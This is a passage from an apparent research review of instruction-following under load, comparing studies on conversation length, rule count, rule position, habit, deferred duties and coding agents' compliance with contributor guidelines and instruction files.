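Other experiments support the idea that models copy their own earlier replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents attend strongly to their previous responses and imitate them as if they were worked examples. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), final answers resembled the preceding reply just as closely whether the conversation had gone well or badly, so the copying seems to be indiscriminate. Errors spread in the same way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models carried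 out long series of simple steps more reliably when they could see fewer of their past turns, and so fewer of their past mistakes. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer, so it may be weaker in current reasoning models.

The most direct test is to edit the conversation history. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. They then changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one change helped, although most changes made no difference. A model's earlier replies therefore matter much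 more at some points than at others. However, the scores measured whether the model completed the task correctly, and nobody has yet run this test on standing rules like Gamage's.

The evidence for dilution is weaker. One variant of Gamage's experiment added twenty descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens. At turn 5 this cut Mistral's compliance with the bullet ban from 73% to 50%, but at turn 25 compliance was 20% with or without the extra text. Another variant, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, used neutral descriptions slightly longer than the cloud ones. These produced 38% of the cloud descriptions' effect in Gemini and none in Llama. If the volume of text alone diluted the rules, the neutral descriptions should have had as large an effect. Gamage also says that restating the rules every seven to ten turns restores compliance, but none of the variants restated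 them.

### Prospective memory and duties due at the end

Mittal started from the psychology of prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later while busy with something else. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) gives the example of taking medicine at 21:00. The cue can be a time, as in this example, or an event, such as meeting the person you have a message for. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) follows a standard account that divides the process into four phases: forming the intention, retaining it, starting to act at the right moment and carrying the action out. Someone can retain the intention but fail to act at the right moment, as when a person misses the 21:00 pill but, if asked at 21:30, knows they were supposed to take it.

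If the analogy holds, a model should easily miss an instruction to end with a certain phrase, because it may write hundreds of tokens before the instruction applies. A ban on commas, by contrast, applies at every token. Unlike a person, the model has the instruction in its context the whole time, so missing the closing phrase is more like failing to act at the right moment than forgetting what one meant to do.

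Across more than 8,000 prompts and three models, Mittal's added tasks lowered compliance with the format rules by 2–21% according to the abstract (the detailed results run from 1 to just under 20 percentage points). With one arithmetic problem added, the largest and smallest changes by type of rule, in percentage points, were:

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
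| Answer in JSON, a structured data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use an exact number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Write in capitals only | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| Keep to a word count | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Each instruction type had six prompts, so DeepSeek's 50-point loss on closing phrases represents three prompts. The pattern across types is more reliable than any single figure, but it only partly fits the timing explanation. Of the four rules with large losses, only the closing phrase has to be carried out at the end. The JSON rule applies to the whole answer, and the bullet rule applies to the total number of bullets in it.

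The all-capitals rule fits this explanation worst. It applies at every token, as the comma ban does, and it amounts to a ban on lowercase letters, which is how one of the prompts words it. If applying at every token protected a rule, models should have kept following this one, but compliance fell by 17 to 22 points in all three models.

### Rules that models applied to half the answer

Adding a second task also made some of the rules ambiguous. In one prompt, the user asks for a rap about Alexander the Great, says to finish the song with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then asks for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and went on to write the summary. The program recorded a failure because the full response did not end with "Peace!", although the user had asked only for the song to end that way.

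This was common. Mittal read all 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a format rule it had kept without that task. In 44 of them the required ending appeared in the middle of the response. In another 125, by Mittal's classification, the model followed the rule in one part of the answer and not in another. So in about 90% of the cases the model had acted on the rule at some point. (The count is approximate. One of the published examples, a word left in lowercase in the middle of a sentence, does not fit its category.)

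Some of these are still plain failures. DeepSeek, told to put its entire response in quotation marks, put them around a speech and left the answer to a trivia question outside. But a model that follows a rule for the first task and drops it for the second has probably applied the rule too narrowly, which is different from forgetting an instruction it was meant to carry out later. Narrow application could also explain why bans on particular words held up so well, since a word banned from an essay is unlikely to come up in an arithmetic answer even if the model no longer applies the ban.

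Another experiment by Mittal reduces the ambiguity by listing up to five rules before a single writing topic, with or without arithmetic problems at the end. One of the rules asks for a postscript, which is also due at the end. DeepSeek followed this rule 100% of the time, Llama 99% and o4-mini 78%. Some models evidently follow a rule consistently even when it is due at the end, although these averages include prompts with no arithmetic.

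It is unclear how much reminders help. Mittal put the rule at the top under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended the prompt with a sentence telling the model to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than with no added task. But the new prompt also left out the original writing task, so there was no second task to confuse the model about the rule's scope. The average response in the arithmetic condition also shrank from 624 tokens to 317. The experiment with several rules tested the reminder sentence on its own and found that it raised average compliance by only 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. In individual conditions, with ten prompts each, the effect ranged from a gain of 30 points to a loss of 30.

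Mittal also reports that format rules reduce accuracy on the task itself, with o4-mini falling from 93% to 27% on arithmetic. However, that compares one problem without a format rule to three problems with a format rule. When the number of problems stays at one, adding a format rule lowers accuracy much less, from 93% to 86% for o4-mini, 88% to 84% for DeepSeek and 94% to 83% for Llama. The scoring, which takes the last number in a response as the answer, may partly explain the 27%, since o4-mini did better with five problems (54%) than with three.

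### Deferred duties in conversation

Better evidence on timing comes from duties that wait for an event. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TriggerBench*, wrote conversations in which the user mentions something early on, such as having put a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other matters and later announces having arrived. The model should speak up about the cello. In most versions the user never asks for a reminder, which makes the task unlike Mittal's explicit rules. But the researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on versions in which the user does ask, and varied both the length of the conversation and whether the final message contained a competing request. A judge model scored the replies:

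| Duty | 2,500 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens, competing request | 40,000 tokens, competing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a risk after something has changed | 100% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Watch a deadline | 81% | 58% | 51% | 33% |
| Return to an interrupted task | 98% | 89% | 73% | 23% |
| Apply a rule the user has set | 99% | 99% | 87% | 84% |

Models clearly perform the first three duties less often under both kinds of load, even though the user asked for them outright. The longer conversation hardly affects the fourth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to wording, since the final message in that group usually repeats words from the user's rule, which gives the model a cue. Delay may therefore reduce compliance less than having to recognise without a cue when the duty applies.

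As contexts get longer, the ability to act on a duty also declines faster than the ability to remember it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the earlier fact, it answered correctly at least 98% of the time in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens. When it had to act on the fact unprompted, its score fell from over 90% in the shortest contexts to under 40% in the longest. Because the two scores start close together, the later gap reflects a faster decline, although the comparison is between two uses of the same information rather than two kinds of instruction.

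Difficulty seems to matter independently of length. In another test, Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition mathematics problem after seeing the early fact and before acting on it. It acted correctly about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 40% after those that took 50,000. Among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it acted correctly 47% of the time if it had solved the problem and 38% if it had not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that harder problems may have left less capacity for the duty, but the runs with unsolved problems could also differ in other ways.

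Newer models lose less, partly because they remind people more readily. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort fell only from 98% to 93% between the short and the long conversations. But even in the short conversations, it stayed silent just 44% of the time when circumstances had changed and no reminder was needed. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulated week of errands and appointments, using a score that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. The average score across eight models was highest, at 65%, when agents could decide whether to switch on periodic prompts to check for due tasks. Forcing a prompt every thirty minutes raised false alarms from 178 to 489 and lowered the score to 58%.

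As tasks get harder, models become less reliable at carrying out duties that come due later in the task. But none of these experiments also tested the same models on a prohibition over the same stretch, so they cannot show that difficulty affects deferred duties more than prohibitions.

### The habit a rule opposes

Models break some prohibitions far more often than others. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers and forbade the natural one, for example by asking for the capital of France but banning "Paris". Rana first measured how likely the model was to give that word without the ban. When the probability was below 20%, the model broke the ban in 5% of samples, and when it was 80% or more, the model broke it in 44%. The ban had the same form every time, so the failure rate changed because of how likely the model already was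 to give the banned word.

Because the model is open, Rana could also examine its attention. For the strongest habits, attention to the words "Do not" was the same whether or not the model obeyed. The difference appeared in the last layers of the network, where the push towards the usual word was stronger in failures. This shows that a model can break a prohibition without attending to it any less, though these very short prompts to one small model do not rule out dilution over 25 turns. The form of the rule may also contribute to failures, because a ban has to name what it forbids. Naming the word made it more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

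Models also break requirements that conflict with strong habits. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, found that models followed rules in line with their usual coding practice more than 99% of the time. Most failures concerned the styling of web pages. In one task, 17 of 21 programs did not use a required styling method, but another rule required a single file, which made that method awkward. In a second task, 19 of 21 broke a ban on inline styles. Tang then tested eight other prohibitions on a single model, nine times each. The model broke a ban on the Python library urllib every time, and the results show no failures for the other seven.

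Neither paper varied load, but a simple model shows how habit could produce what looks like faster decay. Let *r* be the strength of a rule and *h* the strength of the habit against it, and suppose that

log-odds of compliance = *r* − *h*.

Suppose also that a longer conversation weakens every rule equally, lowering *r* from 5 to 3 (the numbers are invented). Compliance falls from 98% to 88% when the habit is weak (*h* = 1) and from 73% to 27% when it is strong (*h* = 4). The second drop is 46 percentage points and the first is 10, but the odds of compliance shrink by the same factor in both cases, about 7.4.

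Most of Mistral's results fit this pattern. The odds of obeying the bullet ban fell by a factor of 11 between turn 5 and turn 25. The same drop in odds would lower compliance from 99.5% to about 95%, or from 99.9% to about 99%. Thirty trials are too few to distinguish such starting rates, and final rates between 87% and 100% are compatible with them. Compliance with the code-block ban fell to 53%, too far to fit the pattern unless habit also grew stronger during the conversation, as it might if the model copied its own slips.

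The comma ban is a problem for this explanation. Ordinary English prose is full of commas, yet all three models Mittal tested obeyed the ban in every prompt of the experiment with several rules. The ban comes from the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, and developers may since have trained models on rules of that type, which could explain the result. If so, how reliably models follow a rule depends partly on what training rewarded, as the explanation from reward holds.

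### Reconciling the two results

The requirements in the two experiments differ in how often they apply. In Gamage's conversations, a requirement applies to every response, so each response that meets it becomes an example for the next. Mittal's closing phrase is required only once, in a single reply, so the model has no earlier reply to copy. Self-reinforcement could therefore help a model keep meeting Gamage's requirements, but it wouldn't help with Mittal's closing phrase.

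Gamage's own figures partly support Mittal. "STATUS:" and AUDIT-OK are both short strings that every response must contain, one at the start and one at the end. Qwen wrote the opening string every time and the closing one in less than half of its write-ups. From turn 10 on, Nemotron also wrote the opening string every time, but the closing one only 57% to 93% of the time. These gaps favour the timing explanation, but use of the closing string showed no consistent trend. Qwen's rate fell from 47% to 33% without the extra tool descriptions and rose from 17% to 37% with them.

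The models' habit of using bullet points broke a prohibition in Gamage's experiment and a requirement in Mittal's. Gamage's models used bullets in a technical report where a rule banned them. In one of Mittal's examples, o4-mini listed three dog names with bullets, as the user had asked, and then used four more for an arithmetic solution.

The loads were different as well. Mittal added a second task to one short prompt with one rule. Gamage added turns to a conversation with eight rules, which slipped further back in the context with every turn, and position in a long context affects compliance in its own right. A single experiment could separate these influences if it did the following:

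1. **Word each rule both ways.** "Write only in capitals" and "never use a lowercase letter" permit the same answers, so any difference between them comes from the form.
2. **Measure the habit first.** Running each prompt without the rule shows how often the output would have complied anyway.
3. **Vary when the rule applies.** It could govern the start of a reply, the whole of it or the end, with wording that leaves no doubt about scope, such as "the last line of your reply, after all the tasks".
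4. **Add turns and tasks separately.** Answers should stay about the same length, so that the number of chances to break a prohibition does not change.
5. **Edit the history.** Replaying the same user messages with earlier replies that all obey the rule, all break it or all read "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did, would isolate self-reinforcement.

If form matters in itself, the difference in compliance between the two wordings of a rule should grow with the load, even with a neutral history. If self-reinforcement protects requirements, their advantage should disappear once the earlier replies no longer contain examples of the required behavior. If dilution is the cause, compliance should fall even when every earlier reply obeys the rule. If habit explains the difference, compliance should fall at similar rates for rules that oppose equally strong habits, whatever their form.

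The experiment would have to be much larger than either of these two. Comparing two drops involves four compliance rates. If each rate is near 50% and rests on *n* independent trials, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the drops is about 1.96/√*n*. Gamage ran 30 trials per condition, which gives a margin of about 36 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take nearly 400 trials per condition.

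## The case that the amount and place of instructions matter more than their kind

A simpler explanation than reward, form or timing is that a model can follow only a limited number of instructions at once. Which ones it drops would then depend on how many there are, where they appear and how long the conversation is. Instructions about procedure or disclosure would have no special weakness. They would be dropped first because deployers tend to put them among many other rules in a long system prompt, which gets further from the latest message as the conversation grows, while the request for the result is usually short and recent. If the accountant instead put the request for the list of claims in a long policy and ended the latest message with the instruction to name unread files, the agent should drop the request for the list first.

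This explanation predicts that, as load grows, compliance with two equally difficult instructions in similar places will fall at the same rate, whatever their kind.

### How small losses multiply

The multiplication that lowered GPT-4o's share of fully compliant answers has a larger effect on longer lists. A model that follows each of *n* rules independently with probability *p* follows all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. With twenty rules at 95% each, it misses one rule on average and follows all twenty in 0.95²⁰ = 36% of answers. Other combinations give:

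| Compliance with each rule | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.02% |

Compliance with each rule stays the same along every row, so these declines involve no attrition. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and used a program to check compliance. Kutomanov reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of how Eliav formatted the rules or where they were placed. This result need not involve attrition either, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, regardless of how many it was given, would also break at least one in almost every answer.

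Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how often models followed each rule and how often they followed every rule in a prompt. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types that a program could check. The share of individual rules followed shrank by about 8% with each added rule. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of individual rules but followed all eight in only 5.7% of cases. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, followed every rule in at least half of its prompts until there were seven rules. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

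Vasileva attributes the collapse to nearly independent failures, but a 41% chance of following each of eight rules would give a pass rate of only 0.08% (0.41⁸), about one-seventieth of the observed rate. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over unequal models. A model that follows 75% of rules and one that follows 7% average 41%, but together they would pass 5% of eight-rule prompts, with the stronger model responsible for nearly all the passes. In some models, several rules also tend to fail together. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 22% of individual rules and passed 22% of whole prompts, and the second figure would be far lower if it dropped rules independently. It often omitted the tags meant to mark its final answer. The program then scored the entire response, where stray text could break several rules at once.

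Retries also helped less than they would have if attempts were independent. With independent attempts, five tries at each prompt would have raised three models' joint success by up to 51 to 54 percentage points. The largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points, so a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again.

### Keywords by the hundred

The best-known test of instruction quantity is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. Kutomanov summarises three patterns of decline in the results. The accuracy of reasoning models such as o3 was almost perfect up to a threshold and then fell quickly, that of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell linearly, and that of GPT-4o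 fell exponentially. When many words were required, most errors were omissions.

Newer models have since surpassed those scores. Arize, which sells monitoring software for agents, reran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models scored about as before, but newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words when asked for about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip.

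Beyond that point, some failures no longer looked like forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical, which at least made the failure obvious. By contrast, a reader would be unlikely to notice that a report was missing 50 of 5,000 required words.

The number of items to process matters as well as the number of instructions. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave models many items to analyse together, such as film reviews. The models did well on single items, but their performance slipped a little with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger numbers. The accountant's folder of fifty files adds this kind of load even if the list of instructions is short.

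### Fifty turns of conversation

Length can be studied while the number of rules stays fixed. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, took rules from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested whether models still followed them after 50 turns. A turn counted as a success only if the reply met every rule then in force. The table gives the fall in that success rate from the first turn to the last, in percentage points:

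| How the rules arrived | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (best overall) | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at turn 1 | 10.5 | 26 |
| Three rules at turn 1 | 24 | 38 |
| One rule at turn 1, others at turns 11 and 21 | 40 | 65 |
| One rule, replaced every ten turns | 11.5 | 23 |

The paper's headline declines are over 11% with one rule, over 38% with three, and over 40% when rules arrive in sequence. The 38% is an average over models, while the other two figures are close to the best model's results. The difference matters for the single rule, where the best model's decline is 10.5 points and the average is 26. If the judge wrongly rejected more responses as the conversation went on, that could explain the smaller decline but hardly the larger one.

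Much of the difference between the first three rows comes from multiplying the compliance rates for individual rules. Suppose compliance with each rule falls from 90% to 64%, a loss of 26 points. The rate of following all three rules then falls from 73% to 26%, a loss of 47 points. If the conversation starts with one rule and ends with three, the score falls from 90% to 26%, a loss of 64 points, which is almost exactly the observed average. The larger drops therefore don't necessarily mean that models lost each rule faster. However, adding rules during the conversation did have some effect of its own, since models did worse once the third rule had arrived than in conversations that had three rules from the start.

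The last row is harder to reconcile with the idea that models follow a rule less reliably the further back it is. By turn 50, the newest rule was only nine turns old, yet average accuracy was 23 points below its starting level, nearly as large a loss as for a rule 49 turns old. Accuracy recovered whenever a new rule was introduced, then declined faster than before. Earlier replies that followed a cancelled rule may have served as examples of the wrong behaviour, as the self-reinforcement account would suggest.

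Canaverde and colleagues sorted their rules into language, style, format and number, but did not report accuracy for each category. They also left out rules about content and rules that small models usually followed without being told. Their results therefore show that long conversations reduce compliance with unusual rules about form, but not whether compliance falls faster for some kinds of rules than for others.

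### Where an instruction stands and how far it reaches

The best-known effect of place is "lost in the middle", a finding by Liu and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews. Models answered questions noticeably more accurately when the relevant document was at the very beginning or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 did worse with the right document in the middle than with no documents. But this finding is about looking up facts, and the evidence on following instructions is less consistent.

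In IFScale, models missed required words late in the list more often than early ones, most noticeably when the list had 150 to 200 words, but the errors evened out again at the highest densities. Another experiment in Kutomanov's review found that GPT-4 favoured required words near the start of a list, while Llama 3 8B favoured those near the end. In Vasileva's prompts, which had at most twelve rules in random order, a rule's position made almost no difference.

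Place matters more when rules are scattered through a conversation. MMMT-IF, an older benchmark that Kutomanov also reviews, gave models up to six format rules over 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 points. This didn't reduce the number of rules or shorten the conversation, so much of the earlier loss must have come from models having trouble finding the rules.

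Recent models are much less sensitive to rules that apply to other parts of a document. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had models draft documents in which each rule governed one section, for example by requiring it to be in German. It kept the number of rules in a given section constant while adding rules to other sections. With each increase in the total number of rules, section scores fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano.

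GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 scored lower on rules that governed the whole response than on the sectioned documents, although the whole-response prompts contained far fewer rules. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 against 0.96, and Kimi K3 averaged 0.84 against 0.95. GPT-5 nano showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.71 against 0.59. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, such as whether the prompt supplied an outline, so a rule's reach may not be the only cause. If reach is a cause, it weakens the claim that kind doesn't matter, because reach is a property of the rule itself, and many procedural and disclosure duties, such as confirming every deletion or naming every unread file, apply to an entire task.

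### Counting rules in identical units

Ten instructions are not a fixed amount of load if some are harder than others. Kutomanov therefore built a test from rules that are all alike. It works as follows:

1. A program writes a meaningless text from common one-syllable nouns. In one small example, four nouns occur five times each, making 20 words.
2. It adds replacement rules, such as "james → hang" and "reign → steal". No rule affects a word that another rule uses.
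3. The model rewrites the text. Only one answer is correct, and the program computes it.
4. Each word due for replacement is a yes-or-no trial. The example has two rules and ten trials.
5. For every trial, the program records the number of rules, the rule's place in the list, the length of the text, the word's place in the answer and the share of distinct words that need replacing.
6. A statistical model estimates how much each factor lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement.
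7. The instruction capacity is the number of rules whose combined cost brings the expected share of correct replacements down to a chosen level, with the other loads at their lightest.

Kutomanov ran 2,958 such tasks on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, which gave 642,430 trials. The capacity at 95% correct was 37 to 38 rules, or 18 to 19 when every word needed replacing. The estimated costs of the separate factors were very unequal:

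| Change in load | Odds of a correct replacement shrink by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Twice as many rules | 1.5 |
| A rule in 65th to 128th place instead of first | 2.9 |
| Twice as long a text, beyond about 270 words (effect at the start of the answer) | 5 |
| Twice as far into the answer, after an initial plateau | 14 |
| Every word needs replacing, instead of very few | over 10,000 |

The difficulty came mostly from having to apply a rule at every word, and the number of rules added little. With eight rules and only eight distinct words, GPT-4o mini made about half the replacements correctly. With eight rules and 64 distinct words, it made nearly all of them correctly, even though the text was longer.

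Some of the errors counted in long answers also come from the model losing its place in the text or stopping early, rather than from failing to follow rules. This happened in a third of the tasks, and the program counted every later replacement as wrong. The length of the text and the share of words to replace affected how often it happened, but the number of rules did not.

The published estimates give a capacity of 37 to 38 rules only if the position losses for all the rules in the list are added together, but each replacement is affected only by the loss for its own rule. With the same fitted estimates, a model with 38 rules and otherwise minimal load would make nearly every replacement correctly. The capacity figure is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting when one instruction in twenty will fail.

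### Identical rules against mixed rules

Kutomanov's test and IFScale each use only one kind of rule. Every rule in the first replaces a word, and every rule in the second requires one, so neither test could have shown compliance with procedural rules falling faster than compliance with content rules. Equality between kinds is assumed in these tests, so it cannot count as a finding in favour of the capacity view.

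Kutomanov reasonably replies that mixed sets don't separate an instruction's kind from its difficulty. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time, it met a specific character count in 62% of cases and supplied a title in all of them. Adding a rule that a model follows 62% of the time to nine that it follows 97% of the time lowers the average from 97% to 93.5%, even if the model follows the other nine exactly as before.

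The way out is to mix kinds but compare rules that start from the same rate, which Vasileva's data allow:

| Rule | Compliance when it is the only rule | Average over prompts with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Include a bullet list | 99% | 67% |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the initial letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |
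| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Compliance with these rules starts at about the same level and ends far apart, so the slopes differ on any scale. Across all the types, structural rules lost twice as much of their starting compliance per added rule as rules about words did (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3 times). The rules were in random order and each prompt was short, so neither place nor length can explain the difference. This is the clearest evidence against the view that only amount and place matter.

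Whether a rule forbids or requires something doesn't explain the ranking either, since the rules that models follow most reliably include both kinds. Most of the rules they follow least reliably require keeping track of the whole text while writing it. Vasileva found that compliance fell faster for rules that answers often narrowly missed, as when a model writes 48 words instead of 50.

Part of the difference may still come from the task rather than the model. Each added rule changes the text that must fit into a set number of sentences, but it rarely makes a particular word harder to avoid. Vasileva plays down such interference because failures of two rules in the same prompt were almost uncorrelated. But that correlation would also stay near zero if each added rule made every count slightly harder. A better test would compare how often a model follows a sentence count when it is paired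 with one particular rule and when it is paired with a different one.

The ranking of the fragile kinds of instruction is also unsettled. In Vasileva's conference abstract, which covers 14 models and 30 rule types, relational rules decayed fastest, at 2.4 times the rate of rules about words. In the fuller version, structural and ordering rules decayed fastest, and some relational rules held up well. Rules about words decayed slowest in both versions.

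In Arize's rerun, GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 required words, but in Vasileva's experiment it followed only 80% of the rules, though no prompt contained more than twelve. Amount clearly matters within one kind of rule, but the number of keywords a model can include is almost no help in predicting how many sentence counts or acrostics it can manage. Neither experiment measured how many procedures or disclosure duties it could keep, because all 36 of Vasileva's rule types concern the text of the answer.

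## Whether the kinds separate as coding work grows longer

Long coding jobs offer a better test of the slope claim than short texts, because many kinds of instruction apply to the same work. A project may tell an agent what the program must do, how to name functions, when to run the tests, what to record in the change log and whether to declare that an AI wrote the code. Many of these rules sit in a repository instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read at the start of a session. However, most researchers studying coding agents vary either the kind of instruction or the load, and those who vary both rarely report compliance for each kind at each load.

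### Different kinds of rule under the same load

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of rule but not the load. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, uses 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source projects. The agent must deliver a complete contribution, including commits (saved sets of changes), tests and a description. Dang and colleagues turned 823 mandatory rules from the projects' published contributor guidelines into small programs that inspect the finished work and the log of the run. Two annotators accepted 87% of the 150 programs they reviewed.

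In runs that fixed the bug, an average of 22.6 rules applied and the agent broke 7.7 of them. The agents had only a link to the guidelines and an instruction to read them. They tried to open the guidelines in 29% of runs and got any of the text in 13%, so most agents broke rules they had not read. In a second condition, a local file listed every rule. Agents opened it in 92% of runs and still broke an average of 6.6 rules, while the share of bugs fixed changed by at most 2 percentage points.

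The table shows compliance with each type of rule, averaged over four models running in OpenHands, a program that gives a model tools for coding. The types ranked in nearly the same order in a second such program.

| Type of rule | Link to the guidelines | Rules supplied in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Programming style | 84% | 86% |
| Specialised changes | 73% | 69% |
| Tests and test style | 71% | 75% |
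| Commits | 63% | 90% |
| Documentation | 62% | 63% |
| Code quality | 42% | 54% |
| Description and release notes | 40% | 59% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 21% | 31% |

Supplying the rules improved compliance most for commits. It made little difference to programming style, where models follow common conventions without being told. Compliance stayed lowest for rules about AI-assisted contributions, which include requirements to disclose the use of AI. Another benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, covers only rules about AI-assisted contributions.

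About half of the violations (50.3%) can be detected only from the log, such as committing code without first running the tests. An appendix lists how many checking programs rely on the log in each project, an average of about six per task. If those programs account for that half, agents broke more than half of the rules checked by log and at most about a quarter of the others. This suggests that agents broke rules about procedures much more often than rules about results. But the estimate is rough, and many of the agents had not read the rules.

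Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked for similar differences in real projects. They examined 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, along with the instruction file in force at the time of each commit. They too compared kinds of instruction without varying the load. Language models extracted the instructions and wrote a checking script for each one. Voria and colleagues could check 2,053 instructions against at least one commit, and mean compliance was 59.8%. The main categories were:

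| Category | Clear, actionable instructions | Checked against a commit | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 3,738 | 1,022 (27%) | 63.6% | 100% |
| Testing | 1,231 | 270 (22%) | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Documentation | 952 | 340 (36%) | 60.2% | 100% |
| Building and running | 767 | 62 (8%) | 69.9% | 100% |
| Development process | 373 | 50 (13%) | 34.0% | 0% |
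| Architecture | 152 | 40 (26%) | 38.2% | 0% |
| All 19 categories | 8,726 | 2,053 (24%) | 59.8% | 100% |

The 34% compliance with development-process instructions fits the suspicion that agents neglect procedures, but it rests on only 50 instructions. When Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least three relevant commits, 14 of the 50 remained. Mean compliance with those 14 was lower, at 25%, but the differences from other categories were no longer statistically significant. Compliance with architecture rules, which concern the result rather than the procedure, was almost as low.

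The third column shows a selection problem. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction (a linter is a program that checks code for likely errors and poor style), but the scripts read only the files, and following the instruction may leave no trace there. Other instructions dropped out because the language model produced no acceptable script or because no commit touched the relevant files. This filtering affects procedures most. The 69.9% for building and running covers only 8% of the instructions in that category, and compliance with the rest could be very different.

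The scripts are also sometimes wrong. One of the researchers read 94 of them and judged 67 (71.3%) faithful to their instruction. The most common error was treating an example in the instruction file, such as a filename, as a requirement, which makes compliance look too low. Also, 62% of all accepted scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to the rule. Voria and colleagues filtered out such commits before scoring, but any they missed would make compliance look too high.

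One of their results bears indirectly on attrition. Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86% either every time or never. If load reduced compliance, agents should follow an instruction in small commits and drop it in large ones, producing more rates in between. However, at least half of the commits changed no more than one file, so load may have varied too little for this pattern to appear. A faulty checking script could also produce all-or-nothing rates by returning the same result for every commit.

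### One simple rule as a session lengthens

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) varied load but tested only one rule. A CLAUDE.md file told Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions. The comment never appeared in sessions without the rule, so every instance was due to the instruction.

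McMillan tested four changes to the file's design: lengthening it from 25 to 500 lines, moving the rule within it, splitting the content across several files, and adding a contradictory instruction elsewhere. None made a detectable difference. For length and contradiction, the data favoured no effect over a sizeable one by about ten or twenty to one. The evidence on position is weaker and doesn't rule out a difference of up to about 6 percentage points. These results count against the view that a file's length and an instruction's position determine whether agents follow it, at least for files of this size.

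The odds of compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code, by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. Over 20 functions, that reduces the odds to about a third of their starting value (0.944²⁰ ≈ 0.32). The direction was the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a second, larger project and for Claude Opus 4.6 on the first. McMillan noticed the trend only after inspecting the data, so it needs an independent test.

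The average also hides large differences between the three tasks that were long enough to show a trend. The last three columns give compliance in files that define components, the reusable parts of a web page:

| Task | Change in odds per function | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | none detectable | 90% | 55% | 84% |
| Rework a sidebar | −4.5% | 66% | 35% | 24% |
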